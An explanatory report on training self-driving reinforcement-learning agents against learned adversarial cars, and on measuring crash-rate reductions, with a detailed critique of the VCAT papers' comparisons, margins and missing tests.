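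A victim that could recognise the attacker from its movements could drive like A in ordinary traffic and like B under attack. It probably wouldn't fully match both, because it would have to act before it could tell what the other car intends.

The share of episodes with attacks also differs from the share of training steps that come from them. In the highway study by Doreste and colleagues, attacked episodes lasted about three steps before retraining, because the attacker caused a crash so quickly. If ordinary episodes ran for the full 30 steps, a batch split evenly between attacked and ordinary episodes would draw only 9% of its steps from attacks. But even when only 10% of episodes include an attack, about 90% of policy A's crashes happen under attack.

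Other teams change the share of episodes with attacks during training. Nie and colleagues raise it from 10% to 90% by the halfway point, although their formula would reach 90% only at the end. They also make the attacks more aggressive over time. Mei and colleagues raise the chance of generating a new attack from 0 to 90% over the first half of training and then keep it there. In the remaining episodes, their agent draws from a library that contains ordinary scenarios and up to five attacks for each. If the library were full and every entry equally likely, fewer than 2% of episodes in the second half would be ordinary.

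### Forgetting ordinary driving

A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that helps it escape an attacker can also change how it drives when nobody is attacking. If training no longer includes ordinary traffic, nothing corrects the change. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and PPO's limit on each update does not prevent it.

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a machine learning study outside driving, reports that training only on adversarial examples can cause this kind of forgetting. Mixing in a moderate amount of the original data substantially improved all three of its performance measures. In Gong and colleagues' robot games, the retrained runner did worse against ordinary opponents, but the StarCraft victim did better. The risk of forgetting therefore depends on the task, and engineers have to test for it by putting the retrained victim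 back into ordinary traffic.

Mei and colleagues' results suggest that the victim sometimes needs surprisingly few ordinary episodes. In ordinary traffic, an agent trained with their full method had a crash rate of 11.8%, compared with 18.7% for an agent trained only on replayed traffic. Under attack, the rates were 31.4% and 40.3%, respectively.

One likely reason is that their attacks change the path of a single car in a recorded traffic scene. The other cars behave as they did in the recording, so an attacked episode still contains a lot of ordinary driving. A VCAT junction has only two cars, so when one is the attacker, there is no ordinary traffic left. Their agent also had more room to improve, since it crashed in 18.7% of ordinary episodes. A victim that almost never crashes in ordinary traffic has little room to improve there, but its driving can still get worse.

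Forgetting can also appear as slow driving, which a crash rate does not measure. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that their victim's caution could count as worse driving if it drove slowly for no reason. They suggest reducing the collision penalty from 1 to 0.5 or 0.1 so that the victim accepts more risk, but leave that experiment to future work. Changing the penalty and changing the share of attacked episodes both adjust the balance between safety under attack and normal progress.

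The options for preserving an agent's ordinary driving depend on its learning algorithm. Some algorithms store old experience in a *replay buffer* and keep learning from it. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes fine-tuning an existing driving policy with two such buffers, one for 200 collision experiences and one for 20,000 others, so that the collisions are not crowded out. A similar buffer could hold ordinary driving experience. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so a PPO victim such as VCAT's has to keep driving new ordinary episodes.

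### Starting from a trained victim or from scratch

VCAT starts the defence phase with a victim that can already drive, which saves time because the victim only has to change how it responds to danger. Sharif and Marijan trained their victims for 610 episodes and retrained them for 306. Doreste and colleagues used 2,000 episodes for each stage. They retrained the victim ten times against the strongest of their ten attackers, which shows whether the result depends on chance in training.

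A trained victim may also have become almost certain of its actions, in which case it rarely tries alternatives and may take a long time to discover that, say, accelerating through the crossing is safer than stopping. Training from scratch avoids this problem and leaves no earlier skill to forget, but the agent has to learn steering, navigation and defence together. Nie and colleagues, who train from scratch, warn that frequent aggressive attacks at the start can destabilise learning, so they introduce them gradually.

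A frozen attacker is also poorly suited to training a new agent, because it learned to exploit the habits of one trained victim. A new agent has different weaknesses and will crash often even without an attacker. Nie and colleagues and Mei and colleagues therefore generate new attacks as their agent changes, while *Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* (2024) describes repeating the attack and defence phases in turn.

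## How should a reduction in crash rate be measured?

When the defence phase ends, engineers stop all learning and count how often the victim still crashes. They divide that count by the number of episodes, the number of scenarios or the distance driven to get a crash rate, though each of these rates omits some information.

### What a crash rate counts

Most simulation studies measure crashes per episode. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the crash rate as the share of episodes in which the tested car crashes into another vehicle. This rate is easy to calculate, but it depends on how long an episode lasts. A car with a 1% chance of crashing in any 10 seconds has a crash rate of 1% in 10-second episodes and 5.9% in one-minute episodes.

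A scenario is a traffic situation that testers can run several times. The share of runs that end in a crash doesn't show how many scenarios a car crashes in. Suppose testers run 100 scenarios ten times each. One car has a 10% chance of crashing in any run, while another crashes in every run of the same ten scenarios and never in the rest. Both crash in about 10% of runs, but the first crashes at least once in about 65 scenarios and the second in only ten. Each scenario also has the same weight in the results, however rare the situation is on real roads.

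On real roads, crashes are usually measured per unit of distance, which also allows comparison with human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and found about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Converting a crash rate under attack into this unit produces a meaningless figure, because no real road consists of one attack after another. For example, if an attacked episode covers 100 metres on average and 80% of episodes end in a crash, the converted rate is about 13 crashes per mile.

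Dividing crashes by distance driven corrects for cars that avoid crashes by covering less ground. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent against attacks that followed hand-written rules. In ordinary traffic it crashed in 15.6% of episodes, compared with 19.9% for a conventionally trained agent, a relative reduction of 22%. But it covered only 62% of its route on average, compared with 73% for the conventional agent. If all the routes were equally long, it had only about 8% fewer crashes per mile. Many studies therefore report route completion, the share of the planned route that the car covers, alongside the crash rate.

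A distance-based crash rate also depends on where the car drives. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites an analysis of a driverless fleet in San Francisco. The fleet began in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove mostly where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above that average.

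A crash rate with any of these denominators counts a scratch the same as a fatal collision. If a victim learns to brake from 15 m/s to 3 m/s before it hits the attacker, the crash has 4% of the original impact energy but still counts as one crash. Conversely, the crash rate falls if a victim learns to avoid minor bumps but not severe collisions. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for studies of automated cars on real roads, warns that a given reduction in minor crashes does not imply the same reduction in severe ones. For this reason, the robotaxi company Waymo reports its reductions separately by severity. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, it reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

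A plain count also ignores who caused the crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The problem is worse in attack training, because the other driver is trying to cause a crash. In Chen and colleagues' work, the vehicle behind the tested car learned to accelerate into it, and each collision counted against the car in front. Some studies of automated cars on real roads compare liability claims instead of crashes, but a simulation needs its own rule for assigning blame.

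### Percentage points and relative reductions

Suppose that a defence lowers the crash rate under attack from 80% to 4% and the crash rate in ordinary traffic from 2% to 1%. There are two ways to express each change:

| | Before | After | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction | Crashes avoided per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 80% | 4% | 76 | 95% | 760 |
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 1% | 1 | 50% | 10 |

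The percentage-point reduction is the crash rate without attacker training minus the rate with it. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the rate without attacker training. If crashes fall from 20 to 10 in a test of 1,000 episodes, the percentage-point reduction is 1 and the relative reduction is 50%. Halving the crash rate would be a large improvement over millions of drives, but in this test it means ten fewer crashes.

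Non-crash rates rise from 20% to 96% under attack and from 98% to 99% in ordinary traffic. They make the improvement in ordinary traffic look even smaller, although the crash rate halved from 2% to 1%.

It is not always clear whether a published reduction in crash rate is relative or in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues write that their method reduced the crash rate by 6.46% in ordinary traffic and 15.18% under attack, but both figures are percentage points. The rate fell from 19.89% to 13.43% in ordinary traffic and from 43.33% to 28.15% under attack. These are relative reductions of 32% and 35%, so in relative terms the method helped about equally in both.

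Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues recommend reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but the same increase from 750,000 to 1,000,000 cuts it by only a quarter.

### Training methods and test attackers

A crash rate under attack describes a victim and an attacker together, so a study should report both. The clearest layout is a table with a row for each training method and a column for each *test attacker*, the attacker that the victim faces when engineers measure its crash rate. These numbers are invented:

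| Training method | Ordinary traffic | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Defended against attacker 1 | 1% | 4% | 30% | 60% |

Attacker 1 learned to crash the conventional victim and then drove against it in the defence phase. Attacker 2 learned by another method, and the defended victim never drove against it in training. Engineers train a new attacker, called a *fresh attacker*, against each victim they test, so each row has its own.

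Crash rates can be usefully compared only within a column. Under attacker 1, the crash rate falls from 80% to 4%, which shows that the victim learned to cope with attacker 1. It may have learned a general skill, such as slowing down when another car's path could cross its own, or only that this attacker always cuts in at the same point.

The column for attacker 2 helps to separate these explanations. The fall from 50% to 30% shows that part of what the victim learned also works against an unfamiliar opponent. The result is more convincing the more attacker 2 differs from attacker 1. Attacker 2 must also make the conventional victim crash often. If it did so in only 2% of episodes, a low crash rate for the defended victim would prove little.

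A fresh attacker is a harder test than attacker 1, which is frozen and cannot respond to the victim's new behaviour, because it can search for whatever weaknesses remain. In the example, the fresh attacker still causes crashes in 60% of episodes, so the defence mostly removed one weakness and left others. Each fresh attacker needs as much training as attacker 1 had, because a badly trained attacker makes any defence look good. Zhang and colleagues do something similar by generating new attacks against each policy they test. However, these attacks come from the same generator used to train their own agent, so they are similar in kind to the ones that agent has already faced.

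The ordinary-traffic column shows whether the defence harmed normal driving, a loss that can outweigh the gain under attack when attacks are rare.

All four comparisons are fair only if the victims differ in nothing but whether they trained against an attacker. But a defended victim has usually also trained for longer, because the defence phase is added to its earlier training. The conventional victim should therefore train for the same number of additional steps in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by training every agent from scratch and changing only the traffic it trains in.

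Comparing crash rates when both the victim and the attacker differ cannot isolate the effect of training. Suppose a study reports only that the conventional victim crashes in 80% of episodes under attacker 1 and the defended victim in 30% under attacker 2. The difference is 50 points, but 30 of them arise because attacker 2 is weaker, since the conventional victim crashes in only 50% of episodes under it. Training lowers the crash rate by 20 points under attacker 2 and by 76 under attacker 1. Even a defence that had no effect would appear to reduce the crash rate from 80% to 50%. The main results table of Cai and colleagues contains comparisons of this kind.

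### Sampling error

A victim that crashes in 5 of 100 test episodes has a measured crash rate of 5%, but another 100 episodes might produce 3 crashes or 8. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If testers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simplest formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of episodes. For 5 crashes in 100 episodes, it gives 0.7% to 9.3%. It works badly when crashes are few, and for 0 crashes it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if the victim could never crash. The Wilson interval avoids this:

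[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Crashes | Episodes | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A test of 100 episodes cannot distinguish a crash rate of 1% from one of 2%. Testers need about 2,300 episodes for each victim to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Ten episodes each would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 4%. Sampling error is therefore a serious problem when measuring small changes in ordinary traffic, but a minor one for large reductions under attack.

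These intervals assume that the episodes are independent. They are too narrow if the victim faces almost the same attack every time. Testers should vary the starting positions, and they can make the comparison more precise by giving both victims the same ones. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tests every policy on the same 100 episodes and analyses the difference between policies within each episode.

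### Variation between training runs

Running more test episodes measures one trained victim's crash rate more precisely, but it does not show whether training again with the same method would produce an equally good victim. Training starts from a *random seed*, a number that determines the network's initial parameters and the random choices made during training. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce victims that drive very differently.

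*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a standard guide to running such experiments, shows how a few runs can mislead. In its example, an algorithm called DQN was trained on a simple navigation task, and about 5% of runs ended very badly. Ten runs have about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case the method looks better and more consistent than it is. About 20 runs were enough to show the true variation, and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

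For a driving agent, rare failures matter most. If nine defended victims crash in 1% of episodes and the tenth crashes in 31%, the average is 4%, though no victim's crash rate is near that. A study that trains only one victim will probably miss the bad one. Studies should therefore publish the result of every training run as well as the average.

The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary and how large a difference the study is meant to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example in which the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs for each method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that studies commonly used only 3 to 10 runs. They argue that using the same fixed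 seeds in every study would not help, because it would not show how a method performs with other seeds.

A few runs can agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three happened to agree.

Attack training adds another source of variation, because the attacker also learns from a random seed. Training ten victims against one frozen attacker measures only how much the defence phase varies. To measure how much the result depends on which attacker the attack phase produces, engineers have to repeat both phases with different seeds.

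The choice of test situations also adds uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated mazes and rooms, separates three sources of error and gives a remedy for each: more training seeds, more test maps and more test episodes. For a driving agent, the test maps correspond to junctions and traffic scenes.

### What "±" can mean

Studies often report results such as "4 ± 2%" without explaining the second number. It may be the standard deviation between training runs, which describes how much individual victims differ. It may be the *standard error*, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which describes the uncertainty of their average. Or it may be half the width of a 95% confidence interval. Patterson and colleagues calculate this half-width by multiplying the standard error by a factor that depends on the number of runs, 4.303 for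 three runs and 2.262 for ten. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 percentage points, the possible values are:

| Meaning of "±" | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard error | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.0 | 1.4 |

With three runs, the same data could appear as 4 ± 1.2% if the margin is the standard error, or 4 ± 5% if it is a 95% confidence interval, which multiplies the standard error by about 4.3. Some studies multiply by 1.96 instead, as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) does. That works for large numbers of runs, but for three it would give ±2.3%, less than half the proper width.

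The "±" may also be only the sampling error across episodes, not the variation between training runs. A single victim that crashes in 4 of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so "4 ± 2%" could describe one victim from one run.

Neither Cai and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues explain what their "±" means. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 13.43 ± 0.88% for their agent in ordinary traffic, measured on 100 test scenarios. Drawing a different 100 scenarios would typically change a rate of that size by about 3.4 percentage points, so the 0.88 almost certainly leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

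## What did the VCAT experiments show about crash rates?

Cai and colleagues' 2024 preprint and 2025 conference paper each report a set of crash results for victims that had finished the defence phase. Victims trained against VCAT's attacker crashed in 0.9% to 10.8% of test episodes, compared with 8.0% to 91.8% for victims trained against other attackers. But the victims mostly faced different attackers in testing, so only a few of the figures can show the effect of the training.

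The victim is a PPO agent in every test. The "alternative reinforcement learning counterparts" that VCAT outperformed, according to the preprint's abstract, are rival attackers rather than other kinds of driving agent. A "DDPG-trained victim" is a PPO driver that practised against an attacker trained with DDPG. An "MC-trained victim" practised against a car that behaved at random, which is the closest the experiments come to conventional training.

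Both papers report non-crash rates. Subtracting these from 100% gives the crash rates below, with the same margins.

### The 2024 preprint

Cai and colleagues tested three victims in four combinations:

| Victim trained against | Test attacker | Crossing without lights | Right turn at lights | Left turn at lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC | VCAT | 83.6 ± 2.6% | 23.2 ± 3.9% | 42.9 ± 5.4% |
| DDPG | VCAT | 91.8 ± 1.6% | 18.0 ± 7.0% | 28.1 ± 3.3% |
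| VCAT | MC | 2.0 ± 1.1% | 0.9 ± 0.2% | 2.7 ± 1.7% |
| VCAT | TD3 | 3.0 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 6.7% | 6.3 ± 3.9% |

At the crossing, the MC-trained victim crashed in 83.6% of episodes against VCAT's attacker, and the VCAT-trained victim crashed in 2.0% against a car behaving at random. This 98% reduction is no evidence that training against VCAT's attacker helped, because the change of test attacker could account for all of it. In the attack ablation, a victim with no defence training crashed in 83.4% of episodes under VCAT's attacker and 1.2% under random control. That is a drop of 82.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 81.6 points between the two trained victims. The drop without defence training was also larger than the difference between the trained victims at the right turn (22.8 points compared with 22.3) and the left turn (44.1 compared with 40.2).

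The MC-trained and DDPG-trained victims did face the same test attacker. Compared with the MC-trained victim, the DDPG-trained one had 22% fewer crashes at the right turn and 34% fewer at the left turn, but its crash rate was 8.2 percentage points higher at the crossing. The DDPG attacker never learned an effective attack at the crossing. If it behaved in some consistently harmless way there during training, the victim may have learned to ignore the other car. But the DDPG attacker also failed at the left turn, where its victim improved, so training against a failed attacker can still be somewhat useful.

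Practice against random control barely changed the victim's crash rates under attack. Under VCAT's attacker, the MC-trained victim's crash rates were 83.6%, 23.2% and 42.9%, compared with 83.4%, 23.8% and 46.0% for the undefended victim. All three differences are within the margins. This is expected, because the random car rarely caused a crash for the victim to learn from. The result also suggests that extra training time alone doesn't make a victim safer under attack, though Cai and colleagues do not say how long each victim trained.

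Only the VCAT-trained victim was tested against the TD3 attacker, so its crash rates have no direct baseline. The attack phase provides an indirect one for the right turn, where TD3 caused slightly more crashes than VCAT's attacker, which reached a crash rate of 23.8%. The VCAT-trained victim crashed in 10.8% of episodes there against TD3, which implies a reduction of at least 13 points, or about 55%. This is the preprint's best evidence that VCAT's defence works against an unfamiliar attacker, but it is weak because it compares a training curve with a test result whose margin is 6.7 points. At the other two junctions, the VCAT-trained victim crashed in only 3.0% and 6.3% of episodes, but Cai and colleagues don't report how often TD3 made an undefended victim crash there.

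### The 2025 conference paper

Cai and colleagues kept the first row of results in the conference paper and replaced the other three. The main change is that two victims now face the attacker based on normalizing flow (NF):

| Victim trained against | Test attacker | Crossing without lights | Right turn at lights | Left turn at lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC | VCAT | 83.6 ± 2.6% | 23.2 ± 3.9% | 42.9 ± 5.4% |
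| NF | VCAT | 11.8 ± 1.6% | 8.0 ± 4.7% | 27.1 ± 3.3% |
| DDPG | NF | 82.0 ± 2.9% | 16.4 ± 1.3% | 13.7 ± 2.7% |
| VCAT | NF | 4.0 ± 1.5% | 5.3 ± 3.7% | 6.4 ± 1.0% |

The last two rows are the only place in either version where a VCAT-trained victim and a victim trained against another attacker take the same test. Neither had practised against NF. The reductions are:

| DDPG-trained compared with VCAT-trained, both tested on NF | Crash rates | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction |
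|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without lights | 82.0% and 4.0% | 78.0 | 95% |
| Right turn at lights | 16.4% and 5.3% | 11.1 | 68% |
| Left turn at lights | 13.7% and 6.4% | 7.3 | 53% |

The 95% reduction at the crossing is the most striking result in either paper, but the baseline is poor because the DDPG attacker had failed to learn there. Against VCAT's attacker, the victim trained with DDPG had a crash rate of 91.8%, compared with 83.4% for a victim with no defence training. Some of the 78-point reduction may therefore exist because the DDPG training made its victim worse.

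The right turn is a fairer comparison, because the rival victim trained against a capable attacker. During the attack phase, the DDPG attacker caused slightly more crashes there than VCAT's did. The VCAT-trained victim still crashed 68% less often than the rival victim. Cai and colleagues argue that VCAT's attacker exposes a wider range of weaknesses, which would explain the result. The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, because it did not vary the range of attacks separately from the method of training the attacker.

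The average crash rate across the three junctions falls from 37.4% to 5.2%, a relative reduction of 86%, but about four-fifths of that fall comes from the crossing.

### Was VCAT better than conventional training?

Neither version tests an MC-trained victim and a VCAT-trained victim against the same attacker. The conference paper does make this comparison for NF, because the MC-trained and NF-trained victims both faced VCAT's attacker, which was new to both:

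| MC-trained compared with NF-trained, both tested on VCAT | Crash rates | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without lights | 83.6% and 11.8% | 71.8 | 86% |
| Right turn at lights | 23.2% and 8.0% | 15.2 | 66% |
| Left turn at lights | 42.9% and 27.1% | 15.8 | 37% |

On these figures, training against one attacker substantially protects a victim against another. This supports the general method of training a victim against a learned attacker, but one of VCAT's rivals produced the result.

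There is a reason to treat the NF row with caution. In the non-crash rates that Cai and colleagues printed, it closely resembles the DDPG row that it replaced:

| Non-crash rate under VCAT's attacker | Crossing without lights | Right turn at lights | Left turn at lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG-trained (2024) | 8.2 ± 1.6% | 82.0 ± 7.0% | 71.9 ± 3.3% |
| NF-trained (2025) | 88.2 ± 1.6% | 92.0 ± 4.7% | 72.9 ± 3.3% |

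Two of the three margins are identical, and each pair of rates differs by a single digit. This could be a coincidence or a copying error in one of the papers, but Cai and colleagues do not comment on it. Only the raw results could show which it is. The largest difference, 8.2% against 88.2%, determines whether training at the crossing failed or succeeded.

The missing comparison between VCAT and conventional training can be estimated from the other results. Under VCAT's attacker, the MC-trained victim crashed more often than the DDPG-trained one at both turns. If that were also true under NF's attacker, VCAT would reduce crashes by at least 68% at the right turn and 53% at the left turn compared with conventional training. At the crossing, the MC-trained victim crashed somewhat less often than the DDPG-trained one. But the VCAT-trained victim crashed in only 4.0% of episodes there, so the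 reduction would still exceed 90% if the MC-trained victim crashed in more than 40%. VCAT therefore probably leads to fewer crashes under attack than conventional training, though this estimate assumes that a victim's weakness against one attacker carries over to another.

It is harder to judge whether VCAT is a better trainer than NF. Cai and colleagues compare the NF-trained victim under VCAT's attacker with the VCAT-trained victim under NF's attacker. At the left turn, for example, the crash rates were 27.1% and 6.4% respectively. Cai and colleagues conclude that VCAT's attacker is more powerful, but the VCAT-trained victim could also be the better driver, or both could be true. Either explanation favours VCAT, but only the second would be evidence that it trains safer agents. Testing the NF-trained victim against TD3 would help to separate the two explanations, because the VCAT-trained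 victim has already been tested against TD3.

### Crashes without a hostile driver

The preprint's test under random control gives some information about whether the defence harmed ordinary driving, when read beside the undefended victim's results in the attack ablation:

| Crash rate under random control | Crossing without lights | Right turn at lights | Left turn at lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended victim | 1.2 ± 0.2% | 1.0 ± 0.1% | 1.9 ± 0.4% |
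| VCAT-trained victim | 2.0 ± 1.1% | 0.9 ± 0.2% | 2.7 ± 1.7% |

The crash rate rose by 0.8 points at two junctions and fell by 0.1 at the third, and all of these changes are smaller than the VCAT-trained victim's margins. The defence seems to have roughly preserved safety in this kind of traffic without improving it. This is an inference from two tables, which Cai and colleagues do not compare, and they do not say whether the two tests used the same conditions.

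The data also cannot rule out an increase in crashes large enough to matter in practice. A rise in the crash rate from 1.2% to 2.0% is two-thirds more crashes, and testers would need about 3,900 episodes with each victim to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The meaning of random control in these tests is also unclear, because the two papers define it differently. One definition gives the car a random starting state, after which it may drive sensibly, while the other gives it random controls, so it may swerve or brake at any moment. Yet the results involving random control that appear in both papers are identical to the last decimal place. Either Cai and colleagues corrected the description or they changed the method without repeating the tests.

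In the conference paper, Cai and colleagues conclude that the VCAT-trained victim can handle natural driving conditions. They use random control to represent those conditions, but the victim's results under random control appear only in the preprint.

Neither version reports how often the victims reached their destinations or how long they took. A non-crash rate counts a victim as successful even if it stops before the junction and waits until time runs out. Chen and colleagues' rule-based controller similarly avoided most crashes but rarely completed a lane change. The published figures don't show whether the VCAT-trained victim learned to slow down briefly and then proceed, or just to stop and wait.

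### The missing tests

Cai and colleagues made few of the possible comparisons, as a grid of the results from both versions shows. Each cell gives the crash rates in per cent at the crossing, the right turn and the left turn. The first row comes from the attack ablation.

| Victim trained against | Tested on MC | Tested on NF | Tested on TD3 | Tested on VCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 1.2 / 1.0 / 1.9 | – | – | 83.4 / 23.8 / 46.0 |
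| MC | – | – | – | 83.6 / 23.2 / 42.9 |
| DDPG | – | 82.0 / 16.4 / 13.7 | – | 91.8 / 18.0 / 28.1 |
| NF | – | – | – | 11.8 / 8.0 / 27.1 |
| VCAT | 2.0 / 0.9 / 2.7 | 4.0 / 5.3 / 6.4 | 3.0 / 10.8 / 6.3 | – |

Eleven of the 20 cells are empty. VCAT's attacker tested every victim except the one that had trained against it. The missing result would show whether the defence phase achieved its immediate aim. If that victim's crash rate at the crossing fell from 83.4% to a few per cent, it would have learned to escape the attacker it practised against. If the rate stayed at, say, 40%, either the training was too short or many of the attacks were impossible to escape. The low crash rates under NF and TD3 make a large fall likely, but those attackers may be easier to avoid.

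*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* compares agents with a conventionally trained baseline, under both the attacks they trained on and unfamiliar ones. The agent trained on the attacks of Zhang and colleagues had a crash rate 15.6 points below the baseline's under those attacks and 7.2 points below it under attacks that followed hand-written rules. For an agent trained on the rule-based attacks, the reduction was 16.8 points under those attacks and 10.6 points under Zhang and colleagues' attacks. About half to two-thirds of the benefit therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Calculating the equivalent share for VCAT would require the missing cell.

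Cai and colleagues usefully tested the victim on attackers it had not encountered, but the NF and TD3 attackers had learned to exploit the victim as it was before the defence phase. They did not train a new attacker against the defended victim in either version of the paper, and both versions list resilience to adaptive adversaries as future work.

Most of the other gaps would have taken little computation to fill. Cai and colleagues had already trained the attackers and victims in the grid, so filling an empty cell required only more test episodes. They ran the simulations on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Testing the MC-trained victim on NF and TD3 would have produced two direct comparisons between VCAT and conventional training.

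Both versions also train and test the victims at the same three junctions, so the results don't show whether a victim that learned to avoid the attacker there could also avoid it at a junction with a different layout.

### Seeds, margins and code

Neither version gives the number of random seeds or test episodes. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a survey of another field that uses the same learning methods, gives 5 to 20 runs as the usual number. Incomplete reporting is common in research on learned attacks and defences. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 studies that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security and found that 39 left some part of the learning problem unclear, such as the state or the reward.

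The margins in the VCAT papers allow a partial check. If a margin s were the sampling error of a crash rate p, the number of test episodes would be

n = p(1 − p)/s²

For the VCAT-trained victim at the right turn, this gives about 21 episodes under TD3 and about 2,200 under random control. Cai and colleagues probably did not vary the number of test episodes that much, so the margins likely measure something else, such as the spread between training runs or between batches of test episodes.

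The large result at the crossing doesn't depend on what the margins represent. Under NF's attacker, the DDPG-trained and VCAT-trained victims differ there by 24 times their combined margin (the square root of the sum of the two squared margins). At the right and left turns, they differ by 2.8 and 2.5 times the combined margin. Those differences are also unlikely to be due to chance if the margins are standard errors from many runs, but the evidence is much weaker if the margins come from two or three runs or from a single trained victim.

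Both papers link to a public code repository, and Cai's website also links to code for the conference paper. Neither paper says whether the repository includes the trained policies, the seeds or the records of individual test episodes, which would be more useful than the training code alone for checking the published crash rates. The website lists no later paper that repeats or extends the VCAT experiments.

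### Was there a "marked reduction in crash rates"?

In the abstract of their September 2024 preprint, Cai and colleagues claimed a "marked reduction in crash rates" and said that VCAT outperformed both conventional training and rival reinforcement learning methods. Their results at that time included no test in which a VCAT-trained victim and a victim trained in another way faced the same attacker, so the results were encouraging but could not show how much of the difference came from VCAT's training.

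The conference paper includes one such test, and its results justify the word "marked" for VCAT compared with DDPG. Cai and colleagues also changed the abstract, which now refers to a "notable reduction" and no longer mentions conventional training. The new wording links the reduction to the attacker's success at exposing weaknesses, which is confusing because a successful attacker raises the victim's crash rate. The reduction must refer to victims after the defence phase, which the new abstract does not describe.

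Cai and colleagues therefore have direct evidence that training against their attacker led to far fewer crashes than training against one rival attacker, in one kind of test at three simulated junctions. They have only indirect evidence that it reduces crashes compared with conventional training, and the size of any such reduction is unknown.

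## Do other studies with a fixed attacker find fewer crashes?

Most other studies with a fixed attacker find fewer crashes. Cai and colleagues never tested a VCAT-trained victim and a conventionally trained one against the same attacker, but other teams have tested victims with and without attack training against the same attacks. The attack-trained victims usually crashed about half as often or less, although in one experiment they crashed more. Some of these teams froze a learned attacker, as VCAT does, while others trained the victim on program-generated attacks.

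### Learned attackers

Sharif and Marijan ran the oldest of these experiments, at a T-junction in CARLA. They first used PPO to train two victims to drive straight across the junction using images from their front cameras, with no third car present. They then trained two attackers for 101 episodes each. One earned most of its reward from collisions. The other got no reward for collisions and learned to leave the road while crossing the junction, which showed the victims unfamiliar images. Sharif and Marijan retrained the victims against each attacker separately, then tested them for 50 episodes against the attacker they had just trained with.

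Their measure differs from an ordinary crash rate. They calculated what percentage of each episode contained an error, such as a collision with another car, and averaged it over the 50 episodes:

| Collisions with other cars, average share of an episode | Victim 1 before retraining | Victim 1 after | Victim 2 before retraining | Victim 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road attacker | 54.8% | 8.3% | 40.5% | 7.0% |
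| Collision-seeking attacker | 19.5% | 25.6% | 9.6% | 39.3% |

Against the off-road attacker, collisions fell by 85% for one victim and 83% for the other. Against the collision-seeking attacker, they rose by about a third for victim 1 and quadrupled for victim 2. Sharif and Marijan attribute the increases to the attacker's deliberate collisions, from which the victims could rarely recover, so they had little chance to learn what would have worked.

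The success against the off-road attacker is also hard to interpret. The average time to the first collision barely changed, from 13.8 to 15.2 seconds for victim 1 and from 14.5 to 14.2 seconds for victim 2. Sharif and Marijan report that the retrained victims could recover after a collision and continue safely. Much of the improvement may therefore be better recovery rather than fewer crashes, and the results do not show how many of the 50 episodes included a crash.

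Some of the benefit may also come from additional practice. Before retraining, with no attacker present, steering errors took the victims out of their lane for 9.3% and 28.3% of an episode. After retraining, those figures fell to 3.6% and 16.9%, even with the off-road attacker present, which suggests that the original training was too short. Doreste and colleagues also object that the victims had never shared the junction with a third car, which made collisions much more likely as soon as one appeared. Retraining them with a harmless third car would have shown how much of the benefit required an attacker.

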